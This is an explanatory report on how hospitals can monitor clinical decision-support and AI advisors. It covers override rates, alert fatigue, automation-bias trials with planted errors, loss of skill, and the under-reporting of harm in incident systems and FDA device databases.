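The later Brigham study also measured harm. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides from six intensive care units and found 81.6% appropriate. They used written criteria, such as whether the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Other reviewers, who did not know these verdicts, then examined the records of patients who had received the drug. They found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness.

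In one case, a clinician overrode a warning and ordered trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, for a patient who was taking the HIV drug ritonavir. The patient's ECG already showed a long QT interval, which raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, and the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers classed the event as possibly related to the override.

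Of the 56 events, 52 were only potential, meaning that the illness or something else could have caused them, and 36 were a prolonged QT interval, a warning sign that may never hurt the patient. The study therefore shows that reviewers can identify the riskier overrides, but not how much harm clinicians would have prevented by following the alerts. Overrides that the pharmacists judged appropriate also carry some risk. If both rates apply to the 1,636 overrides after which patients received the drug, about three-quarters of the events followed appropriate overrides, because there were so many more of them.

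Whether an override is safe often depends on what the clinician does next. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care, all by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. They judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate at first sight, then checked whether the clinicians had done what they said they would. In 121 of these cases the clinician had chosen the reason "will monitor as recommended", but only 43 patients (35.5%) had the recommended monitoring. Clinicians kept 21 of 35 promises to adjust a dose. Only 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) were both appropriate and properly followed up. A hospital that accepted the recorded reasons as evidence of follow-up would have greatly overestimated that share.

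Patients also do not necessarily do better when clinicians accept more alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing (odds ratio 2.08), but the fall in the harmful interactions they targeted was small and not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), covers many kinds of medication advice and is more favourable. It finds moderately strong evidence of fewer errors, but only weak evidence of less harm.

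### Why clinicians ignore alerts

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who get too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, pay less attention to alerts, including important ones. This could happen in several ways, which call for different remedies. Clinicians may have too much work to consider each alert. They may have learned that most alerts are useless. Or they may have seen the same alert so often that they no longer notice it.

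Ancker, Edwards and colleagues compared these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about things like vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts, over three and a half years.

Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of acceptance. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept about 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in this share was associated with a 10%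 drop in acceptance.

The researchers found little sign that clinicians simply got used to an alert. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are not many, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

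These results favour irrelevance and repetition over workload as explanations for alert fatigue, but nobody judged whether the overrides were appropriate, which is the most important question for safety. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode its repeats 88% of the time, which may show inattention or only that they had already made up their minds. The drug alerts add little evidence, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the acceptance rate could hardly fall further.

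Timing also affects how staff respond to alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. One had opened a chart "with a very specific goal" and did not want to update the patient's resuscitation status just then. Staff might respond better to the same alert if it appeared later.

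Sometimes ignoring alerts is reasonable. Ancker and colleagues mention research in which the rate at which people respond to an alarm comes to match how often it proves worthwhile. If 7% of alerts are right, as in the Seoul sample, a doctor who ignores nearly all of them will usually be correct but will still miss some that matter. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the danger. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* would tolerate them "for things that are more serious".

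### Measure alert fatigue against a baseline

Alert fatigue is often diagnosed, but there is no agreed test for it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave an operational definition, meaning a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

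Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. For example, reviewers might find that clinicians followed 70 of 100 correct alerts of one type in an advisor's first three months, but only 50 of 100 a year later. The difference is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the rate is just as low in the next quarter, and the ward has not been unusually short of staff, it is reasonable to suspect fatigue.

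Nobody has yet tested whether this measure tracks fatigue, and it has two weaknesses. The baseline may be measured too late, because clinicians who already receive dozens of other alerts a day may be tired of them before the new advisor arrives. The rate of appropriate responses also falls both when clinicians reject correct advice, as in alert fatigue, and when they accept wrong advice, as in automation bias (the tendency to trust automated advice without enough checking). A hospital should therefore track the two error rates separately. Otherwise it might mistake automation bias for alert fatigue and make the advice more prominent.

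Comparing types of alert can also help separate fatigue from bad design. Ray and colleagues argue that similar override rates for every type would point to fatigue. If clinicians mishandle only drug interaction alerts, those alerts may be unclear about how serious the danger is. Showing fewer of them might then do little good and could remove some that patients need.

### Sample overrides and acceptances

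To fill in the table for systems A and B, a hospital has to look at individual cases:

1. Draw one random sample of overrides and another of acceptances for each important type of advice. First decide what counts as an override, including an order that a clinician deletes and then enters again.
2. Have two reviewers decide independently whether the advice was right for the patient, given what the clinician could have known at the time. They should do this before they see how the clinician responded.
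3. Show the reviewers the response and let them judge it. If the clinician promised to monitor the patient, check whether she did.
4. Repeat this at regular intervals, and keep separate results for each type of advice and each group of users.

The reviewers need written criteria. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues collected, 11 reported how well reviewers agreed, and agreement was good, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In Seoul, kappa was only 0.47 for whether an alert was right and 0.28 for whether the doctor's response was right. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, as they did there, but with values this low, a small change over time could still come from the reviewers.

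The hospital must also weight the two samples. Suppose that the example hospital's clinicians override 10,000 of the 100,000 pieces of advice they receive in a year. Of these overrides, 2,000 are wrong, and so are 2,000 of the 90,000 acceptances. If reviewers check equal numbers of each, they will find errors in 20% of overrides and 2.2% of acceptances. The simple average is 11%, but the true rate of wrong decisions is

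0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2.2% = 4.0%.

The overrides look nine times as bad, yet the acceptances contribute just as many errors.

Override rates need to be reported separately for each type of user because a change in staff can look like a change in behaviour. In the New York study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%. A clinic that hired more nurse practitioners would probably see its override rate fall even if everyone kept working as before.

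The comments that clinicians type when they override an alert are worth reading too. *Cranky comments* reports that they revealed malfunctions in 26% of the rules active in the system studied. It suggests that hospitals with few staff start with comments containing words from a list of irritated language. Reading comments finds alerts that annoy people, so it complements the search for missing alerts, but it would do little to reveal wrong advice that clinicians are happy to accept.

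### A falling override rate is ambiguous

When the override rate falls, staff may have stopped checking the advice, though managers may welcome the fall as a sign of trust in the advisor. The table shows several ways the example hospital's figures could change in a year, assuming that a decision is wrong whenever clinicians reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. At the start, 90% of the advice is correct.

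| What happens | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Override rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Clinicians reject more right advice | 2,500 | 2,000 | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Clinicians accept more wrong advice | 2,000 | 2,500 | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Both happen, half as much each | 2,250 | 2,250 | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| The advisor makes fewer mistakes | 2,014 | 1,875 | 9.5% | 3.9% |

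The hospital could easily detect a fall in the override rate from 10.0% to 9.5%, because after about four months the drop would be three times its standard deviation. But the rate falls by the same amount whether the advisor improves or clinicians let 500 more errors through. In the fourth row, the hospital also has 500 extra errors, but the override rate does not change.

A fall in the override rate should therefore prompt a review of recent acceptances, especially of advice that reviewers consider wrong. If clinicians used to reject 80% of wrong advice and now reject 75%, they are checking less well, whatever the overall rate. If wrong advice is too rare in a random sample to show this quickly, experiments with deliberately wrong advice can give a clearer answer. The hospital should also record when it switches off useless alerts, because it needs a new baseline after such a change. Ancker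 and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts.

### Advisors with no override button

When a chat-style advisor records no overrides, the hospital has to work out from users' later actions whether they followed the advice. Some researchers already do this for ordinary alerts. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race* counted a response only if the alert led to an action such as placing an order, opening an order set or recording a diagnosis, so clicking to acknowledge the alert did not count.

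For a chat-style advisor, the hospital could keep the following alongside each answer:

| What to log | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Text the user copies into the record | She accepted the answer | She may retype advice she accepts, or copy text in order to correct it |
| Changes between the advisor's draft and the final note | She rejected part of it | Turning 5 mg into 50 mg adds one character; rewriting a paragraph may change only the style |
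| Follow-up questions | She doubted the answer | She may only want more detail |
| Later orders, prescriptions and diagnoses | Her decision matched the advice | She might have made the same decision without it |

Later orders are probably the most useful of these, but the hospital has to decide how long to wait for them. Park and colleagues used 48 hours for a repeated prescription in an emergency department. In primary care, Slight and colleagues allowed three days for promised tests related to methotrexate, a drug that can damage the bone marrow, and 12 weeks for a promised test of long-term blood sugar. If the hospital used a single short limit, it would count many slow but proper responses as overrides.

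One answer can also contain several recommendations. If an advisor suggests stopping a drug, ordering a blood test and seeing the patient again in two weeks, and the doctor orders only the test, she has accepted one recommendation and apparently rejected two. The hospital should therefore record each recommendation separately. Software can do a first pass at splitting the answers and matching them to orders, but someone should check a sample by hand.

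Advice to do nothing, such as a recommendation against a scan, is the hardest to follow up because there is no later order to compare it with. For a small random share of such answers, the hospital could ask users one question about what they had planned to do before seeing the advice. It should keep these questions rare, or clinicians will start dismissing them too.

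## Test whether staff still catch wrong advice

A hospital that has clinicians review an AI advisor's advice expects them to stop most of its mistakes. In the example hospital, clinicians reject 80% of the wrong advice, so they follow wrong advice in 2% of decisions. If they accepted everything, that share would be 10%, and their review would add no protection. Since override logs don't measure how carefully clinicians check, a more direct test is to give them advice known to be wrong and count how often they catch it.

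### Following wrong advice and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias can lead a clinician to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook something because the advisor did not mention it (an error of omission). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors working with AI, describes an experiment on each type of error.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

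In the second experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Both experiments included far more AI errors than a screening clinic would normally see, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is in practice.

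An advisor can err by omission, for example by listing three possible diagnoses and leaving out the right one. As with the missing alerts at Brigham, the doctor then has nothing to override.

### A trial with trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of whether physicians trained to use AI still catch errors in its advice. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from short written descriptions, called vignettes. They could use their ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group of 22 received the model's original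 recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations into which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes.

Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

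These averages cover all six vignettes, including three without errors. If the errors affected scores only in the other three, they lowered those scores by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

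The trial shows that a hospital can't assume its staff will catch errors just because they have attended a course. It doesn't show that training is useless. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so nobody knows how an untrained group would have done.

### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician would presumably also do worse after reading a colleague's mistaken note, and few people would call that automation bias. The trial can't settle this because no group received the same errors from a person, and no group worked without advice.

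To separate the two explanations, a trial would need to give three groups the same cases. One group would get no advice, another would get wrong advice labelled as an AI's, and a third would get the same wrong advice labelled as a colleague's. If both kinds of advice did equal harm compared with no advice, the wrong information would be enough to explain the harm. If the advice did more harm when labelled as an AI's, something about automation would be adding to the harm.

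Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran an experiment with the two advice groups but no group without advice. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, which was wrong in two of each doctor's eight cases. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and its stated source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality but followed it just as much.

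This supports the objection, at least for chest X-rays. If staff tend to agree with advice whatever its source, a course on the weaknesses of AI may not solve the problem. But the institution is still at risk, because a faulty AI advisor can give the same wrong advice to all 500 clinicians in the example hospital, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only a few people.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that showing AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance, because doctors would look at the case themselves first. This may help but is not enough by itself, since the physicians in Pakistan over-relied on ChatGPT even though they could choose whether to consult it.

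### Errors that doctors missed in real discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that tested doctors' review of real documents in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge papers drafted either from a standard template or by a language model. They analyzed 117 of these cases, 58 of which had drafts from the model. Doctors edited 48 of those 58 drafts before signing.

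| Type of error in the model's drafts | Errors | Corrected by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that the patient's record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviations expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) |

A likely reason for the gap is that a doctor who remembers the patient will notice an unsupported statement, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation resembles something that is in the chart. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or morphine sulfate. A hospital that only counted edits would have seen that doctors changed 83% of the drafts and concluded that they were checking carefully.

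Reviewers in this trial rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the papers about equally well in both groups. The trial was run at one centre and did not follow the children's later health. Its main lesson for testing is that staff can be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another, so hospitals need to score each kind separately.

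### Experience and opinions are poor substitutes for a test

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from experience when an AI advisor is wrong. Each of 105 physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 invented patients, and saw the result after each decision. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

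The physicians treated 89% of the patients the AI labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise it. They had no information about the patients beyond the AI's label, so they may have relied on it more than they would in a clinic. On the other hand, real patients rarely provide such quick and clear feedback.

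Surveying staff about how much they trust the advisor is easier than testing them, but the results may mislead. In the first of these experiments, physicians' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict whom they treated. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of many studies, did find that clinicians who trusted AI more tended to accept more of its recommendations. But opinions and behaviour can still differ, as they did for the radiologists who rated AI advice lower and followed it anyway.

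### Loss of skill

Even clinicians who try to check the advice need the skill to recognise a mistake, and they may lose that skill if they seldom work without the advisor. This is a slower form of the same failure, and it can stay hidden as long as the advisor works well.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, when they worked without AI. According to Sánchez, the rate was 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

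The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the season, rather than the AI, may have caused the fall. For example, if doctors chose to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would find fewer in the remaining colonoscopies even if their skill had not changed. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors went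 from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was not a significant change after adjustment.

The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The confidence interval is also consistent with a modest loss. The timing of the Polish measurement is closer to a hospital's situation, because staff are still relying on an advisor when it fails silently.

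### Record the clinician's judgment before showing the advice

For a small random share of decisions, the software can prompt the clinician for their own answer before it displays the advice. When reviewers later establish the right answer, the hospital can see how the advice changed the clinician's answer.

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the clinician |
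| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician caught the error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The clinician might have made the error anyway |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the clinician |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician rejected useful advice |

Without the first column, the top and third rows look identical, and the hospital might blame automation bias for mistakes that clinicians would have made alone. The last row matters too. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult vignettes. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but teaching staff to distrust all advice would clearly have a downside.

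If the example hospital asked clinicians for a first judgment in 2% of decisions, or 2,000 a year, each clinician would answer about four questions a year. At 30 seconds each, the questions would take about 17 hours across the whole hospital. About 200 of the 2,000 decisions would involve wrong advice, and clinicians would normally follow it in about 40. If they caught 75% of errors instead of 80%, they would follow it in about 50. The count varies by about 6 through chance alone, so this method can help explain a decline in checking but would struggle to detect one within a year.

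Asking clinicians for their own diagnosis first may also change how they treat the advice. Those who have committed to a diagnosis may check the advice more carefully than usual, or defend their first idea against good advice. Busy clinicians may type anything to dismiss the question. The hospital should therefore compare final decisions in the sampled cases with those in other cases before it treats the sample as typical.

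### Run exercises with planted errors

An exercise can show staff many more errors than they would meet in the same amount of ordinary work. It needs a training copy of the advisor, with the same screens and invented patients. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a small version for second-year medical students, who had a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then worked with a chatbot built into a web application. For a hospital's staff, the exercise should have these features:

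- Several kinds of error, including wrong recommendations, missing warnings and small mistakes of detail, with a separate score for each.
- Plenty of correct advice, so that a clinician who rejects everything does not get a high score.
- Some cases shown without advice to a random share of participants, to reveal how hard the cases are.
- New cases of similar difficulty in each round, with the same proportion of errors.
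- An explanation of every planted error at the end of the session.

Suppose that all 500 clinicians in the example hospital spend 75 minutes a year on six vignettes with three planted errors, as in the Pakistani trial. This takes 625 hours of staff time and yields 1,500 responses to wrong advice. If the share of errors caught falls from 80% one year to 75% the next, the difference is 3.3 times its standard error. Reviewers would have to judge about 15,000 decisions to observe 1,500 pieces of wrong advice in ordinary work. The calculation treats every response as independent, which is optimistic because some clinicians catch more errors than others. Testing the same people in both years reduces this problem.

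A single department can detect only a large change. Twenty clinicians would give 60 responses a year, which is enough to detect a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of wrong advice they catch, but too few to distinguish a fall to 75% from chance.

Planting errors in half of the cases saves time, but participants may become suspicious and check more carefully than they do at work. At the advisor's true error rate of 10%, each clinician would need to complete 30 vignettes to give the same number of responses to wrong advice. That would take each of them more than six hours, and few hospitals would pay for it. It is more realistic to accept that the exercise probably overstates how many errors staff catch, and to look for changes between rounds.

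### The ethics of planted errors

Hospitals should not plant errors in the care of real patients. A hospital could show a doctor false advice about a patient and block the order if the doctor accepts it, but the block might fail, or the doctor might give the instruction to a nurse in person. Staff who discover that the hospital feeds them false advice may also start to reject good advice.

Even in simulation, the exercise involves some deception. The hospital can tell staff beforehand that some of the advice will be wrong, without saying which. It should report results by department and not use them for discipline, both out of fairness and because scores from two or three planted errors are very weak evidence about any one clinician. In the X-ray experiment, each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice. About 28% of radiologists got both right and about 28% got both wrong, which Gaube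 and colleagues interpret as wide variation between individuals. But radiologists got about half of these cases right overall, and coin tosses would produce a similar split, with 25% getting both right and 25% getting both wrong.

### Schedule unaided work

To measure loss of skill, a hospital needs to know how staff perform without the advisor. It should measure this before introducing the advisor, since it cannot recover the baseline later. Sánchez proposes audits of unaided competence as a safety indicator but notes that researchers still have to test whether such audits work.

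For scans and other stored images, clinicians can record an unaided reading and then switch the advisor on before they make the final decision. The patient still benefits from the advice, and the test only takes extra time. In a live procedure such as colonoscopy, a doctor working unaided may miss something the AI would have helped to find. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. If a hospital's doctors benefited as much, then for every 100 colonoscopies done without AI, about 14 patients would have an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Unaided work would do little harm to the patients of doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from the AI.

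Periods of work without the advisor should be no longer than the measurement requires, but they must include a fair number of cases. If a doctor performs 100 unaided colonoscopies before the AI arrives and 100 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points in the detection rate, as in Poland, is only about as large as its standard error, so a hospital would have to pool several doctors' results to detect it. The hospital should also choose the unaided sessions at random, or doctors may keep the advisor for their most difficult patients and make the comparison misleading.

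### How far vignettes predict behaviour with real patients

Clinicians responding to a vignette aren't interrupted, can't harm a patient, and know that someone is testing them, which probably makes them look more careful than they are at work. They also can't examine the patient or ask further questions, which might be how they would catch the error at work, so the test probably makes them look less able than they are. It is unknown whether vignettes overstate or understate how well staff catch wrong advice overall.

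Clinicians also miss wrong advice in real care. Doctors missed 16 of 22 wrong abbreviations in children's discharge papers, and clinicians in the first Kenyan study adopted more than half of the potentially harmful recommendations at least in part. A hospital can use an exercise to compare years, departments or types of error, but an 80% score does not prove that clinicians stop 80% of errors on the wards.

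If wrong decisions in the example hospital rose from 4.0% to 4.5% because staff had begun to catch 75% of wrong advice instead of 80%, a yearly exercise would detect the failure, but possibly not until a year after the decline began. By then, about 500 extra decisions would have gone wrong. The same rise could also occur because the share of advice that was wrong had grown from 10% to 12.8% while staff still caught 80% of it. The exercise would not detect this, because its score would stay at 80%.

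## Collect reports of harm and near misses

An exercise with planted errors can only include mistakes that somebody thought of. Staff may encounter others in ordinary work, and hospitals ask them to file incident reports, which are short forms describing events that harmed a patient or nearly did. Hospitals lose cases at every step between the event and the discovery of a faulty advisor. Someone has to notice the harm, consider it worth reporting, connect it with the advisor and file the report, and then someone else has to investigate.

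### How much harm hospitals record

HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, has measured some of these losses. In its study that found hospitals missed about half of harm events, reviewers searched the records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and identified 299 harm events. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether each event appeared in their incident reports or other surveillance systems. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals responded for 266 of the events in 2023. They had no record of 49%, and for another 16% the answer was unclear, perhaps because nearly five years had passed. Only 94 events, or 35%, were certainly in the hospitals' systems.

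Most of the known reasons concern the decision to report. Staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases, and in 18% the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events. Staff did not see 61% of all events as reportable, and they did not report another 25% that they would usually have reported. Hospitals have therefore improved since then, but the main obstacle seems to be the same.

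Harm from medical care is easy to mistake for an illness the patient already had. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) describes a hospital whose staff believed a patient had arrived with an intestinal infection. Physicians who reviewed the record found the infection had developed more than three days after admission. An AI advisor's mistakes would be just as easy to attribute to other causes.

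Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. The 35% also overstates how much staff report, because it includes events captured without a nurse or doctor filing a form. Hospitals most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%).

Even when a hospital captures an event, it may not investigate it. Of the 48 captured events that the inspector general had enough information to follow, hospitals investigated 17 and made changes after 11. When they did not investigate, they often said that the event was a known complication or that they had already dealt with the cause. These reasons are sensible for a single event, but they would let a silent failure go unnoticed. Bleeding is a known complication of blood thinners, so if an advisor recommended slightly too high a dose,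 each extra bleed would look expected.

Outside authorities hear of even fewer events. HHS OIG judged that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and hospitals reported five. In one case that should have been reported but was not, a patient died after a five-day delay in surgery for dying intestinal tissue.

### Few reports mention AI

None of these figures measures how often staff connect harm with an AI advisor. The few Pennsylvania reports in which staff blamed AI come from the Patient Safety Authority's preliminary search of a limited sample. In most of the reports that mentioned AI, it had helped, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed, or by warning that a patient was about to get out of bed, though staff often could not reach the patient in time to prevent a fall. In one kind of report where AI contributed to the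 problem, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were slow to find an urgent one.

Such reports may be rare partly because staff don't know an advisor was involved. *As AI becomes integral to nursing, AI involvement becomes key* (Pearson, 2026) describes a survey in which 44% of nurses regularly used AI, up from 15% a year earlier. One in five said AI tools appeared in their work without announcement or explanation, and 46% had received no AI training in the past year.

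People who work in safety often don't know whether they have seen an AI error either. ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% did not know. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and people who had seen errors may have been more likely to respond, so these figures are not error rates. But if a third of such a group don't know whether they have seen an error, a low number of reports is weak evidence of safety.

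### The federal database of device reports

The US also collects reports nationally. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about certain deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause them. These reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). MAUDE covers only devices, so a hospital would find little there about decision-support software that is not regulated as a device.

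*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI-enabled devices. It reports that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. In its breakdown by product type, however, the four largest types account for only 776 reports, or 82%. On either figure, nearly all of the 823 devices had few reports or none.

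The number of reports is a poor measure of a device's safety. One blood glucose meter had 275, but many described user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. Its manufacturer may also be unusually conscientious about reporting. A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that had not reached the right people. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports.

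Many reports also lack the details an investigator needs. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 (25.2%), but 148 (34.5%) did not contain enough information to tell. These devices were all known to contain AI, so the task would be harder for a hospital that starts with an unexplained injury.

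Better forms would not solve the whole problem, because some failures do not show in any single case. Babic and colleagues describe a device that tells 100 patients they each have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. If the predictions were accurate, about 80 would have it. But no single healthy patient proves the device wrong, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. A doctor would have nothing to report, and the error appears only when somebody compares the whole group's predictions with their diagnoses.

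Drift is a similar problem, and the FDA's system has no category for it. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if the training data or the conditions of use have changed substantially. That would help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but a hospital may start to admit different patients without the manufacturer hearing of it, and this may change the advisor's accuracy.

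*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be inferred from the absence of a report. The study followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled, and looked for earlier signs of trouble in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
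|---|---|---|
| Both MAUDE and the European notices | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Devices with reports were much more likely to be recalled, so the reports are informative. However, about half of the recalled devices had no entry in either source, and half of the recalls came more than 458 days after FDA authorisation. Among the recalled devices, the most common problem in the reports was how people used the device, not the software itself. A hospital should therefore investigate both.

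### About 18 reports under different headings

Suppose that one in ten wrong decisions in the example hospital harms a patient. The 500 extra wrong decisions then cause 50 extra harm events a year. If the national figures apply, the hospital will deal with them as follows:

| Step | Extra cases a year |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 |
| Decisions that harm a patient | 50 |
| Harm events certain to reach the hospital's systems (94 of 266) | 17 or 18 |
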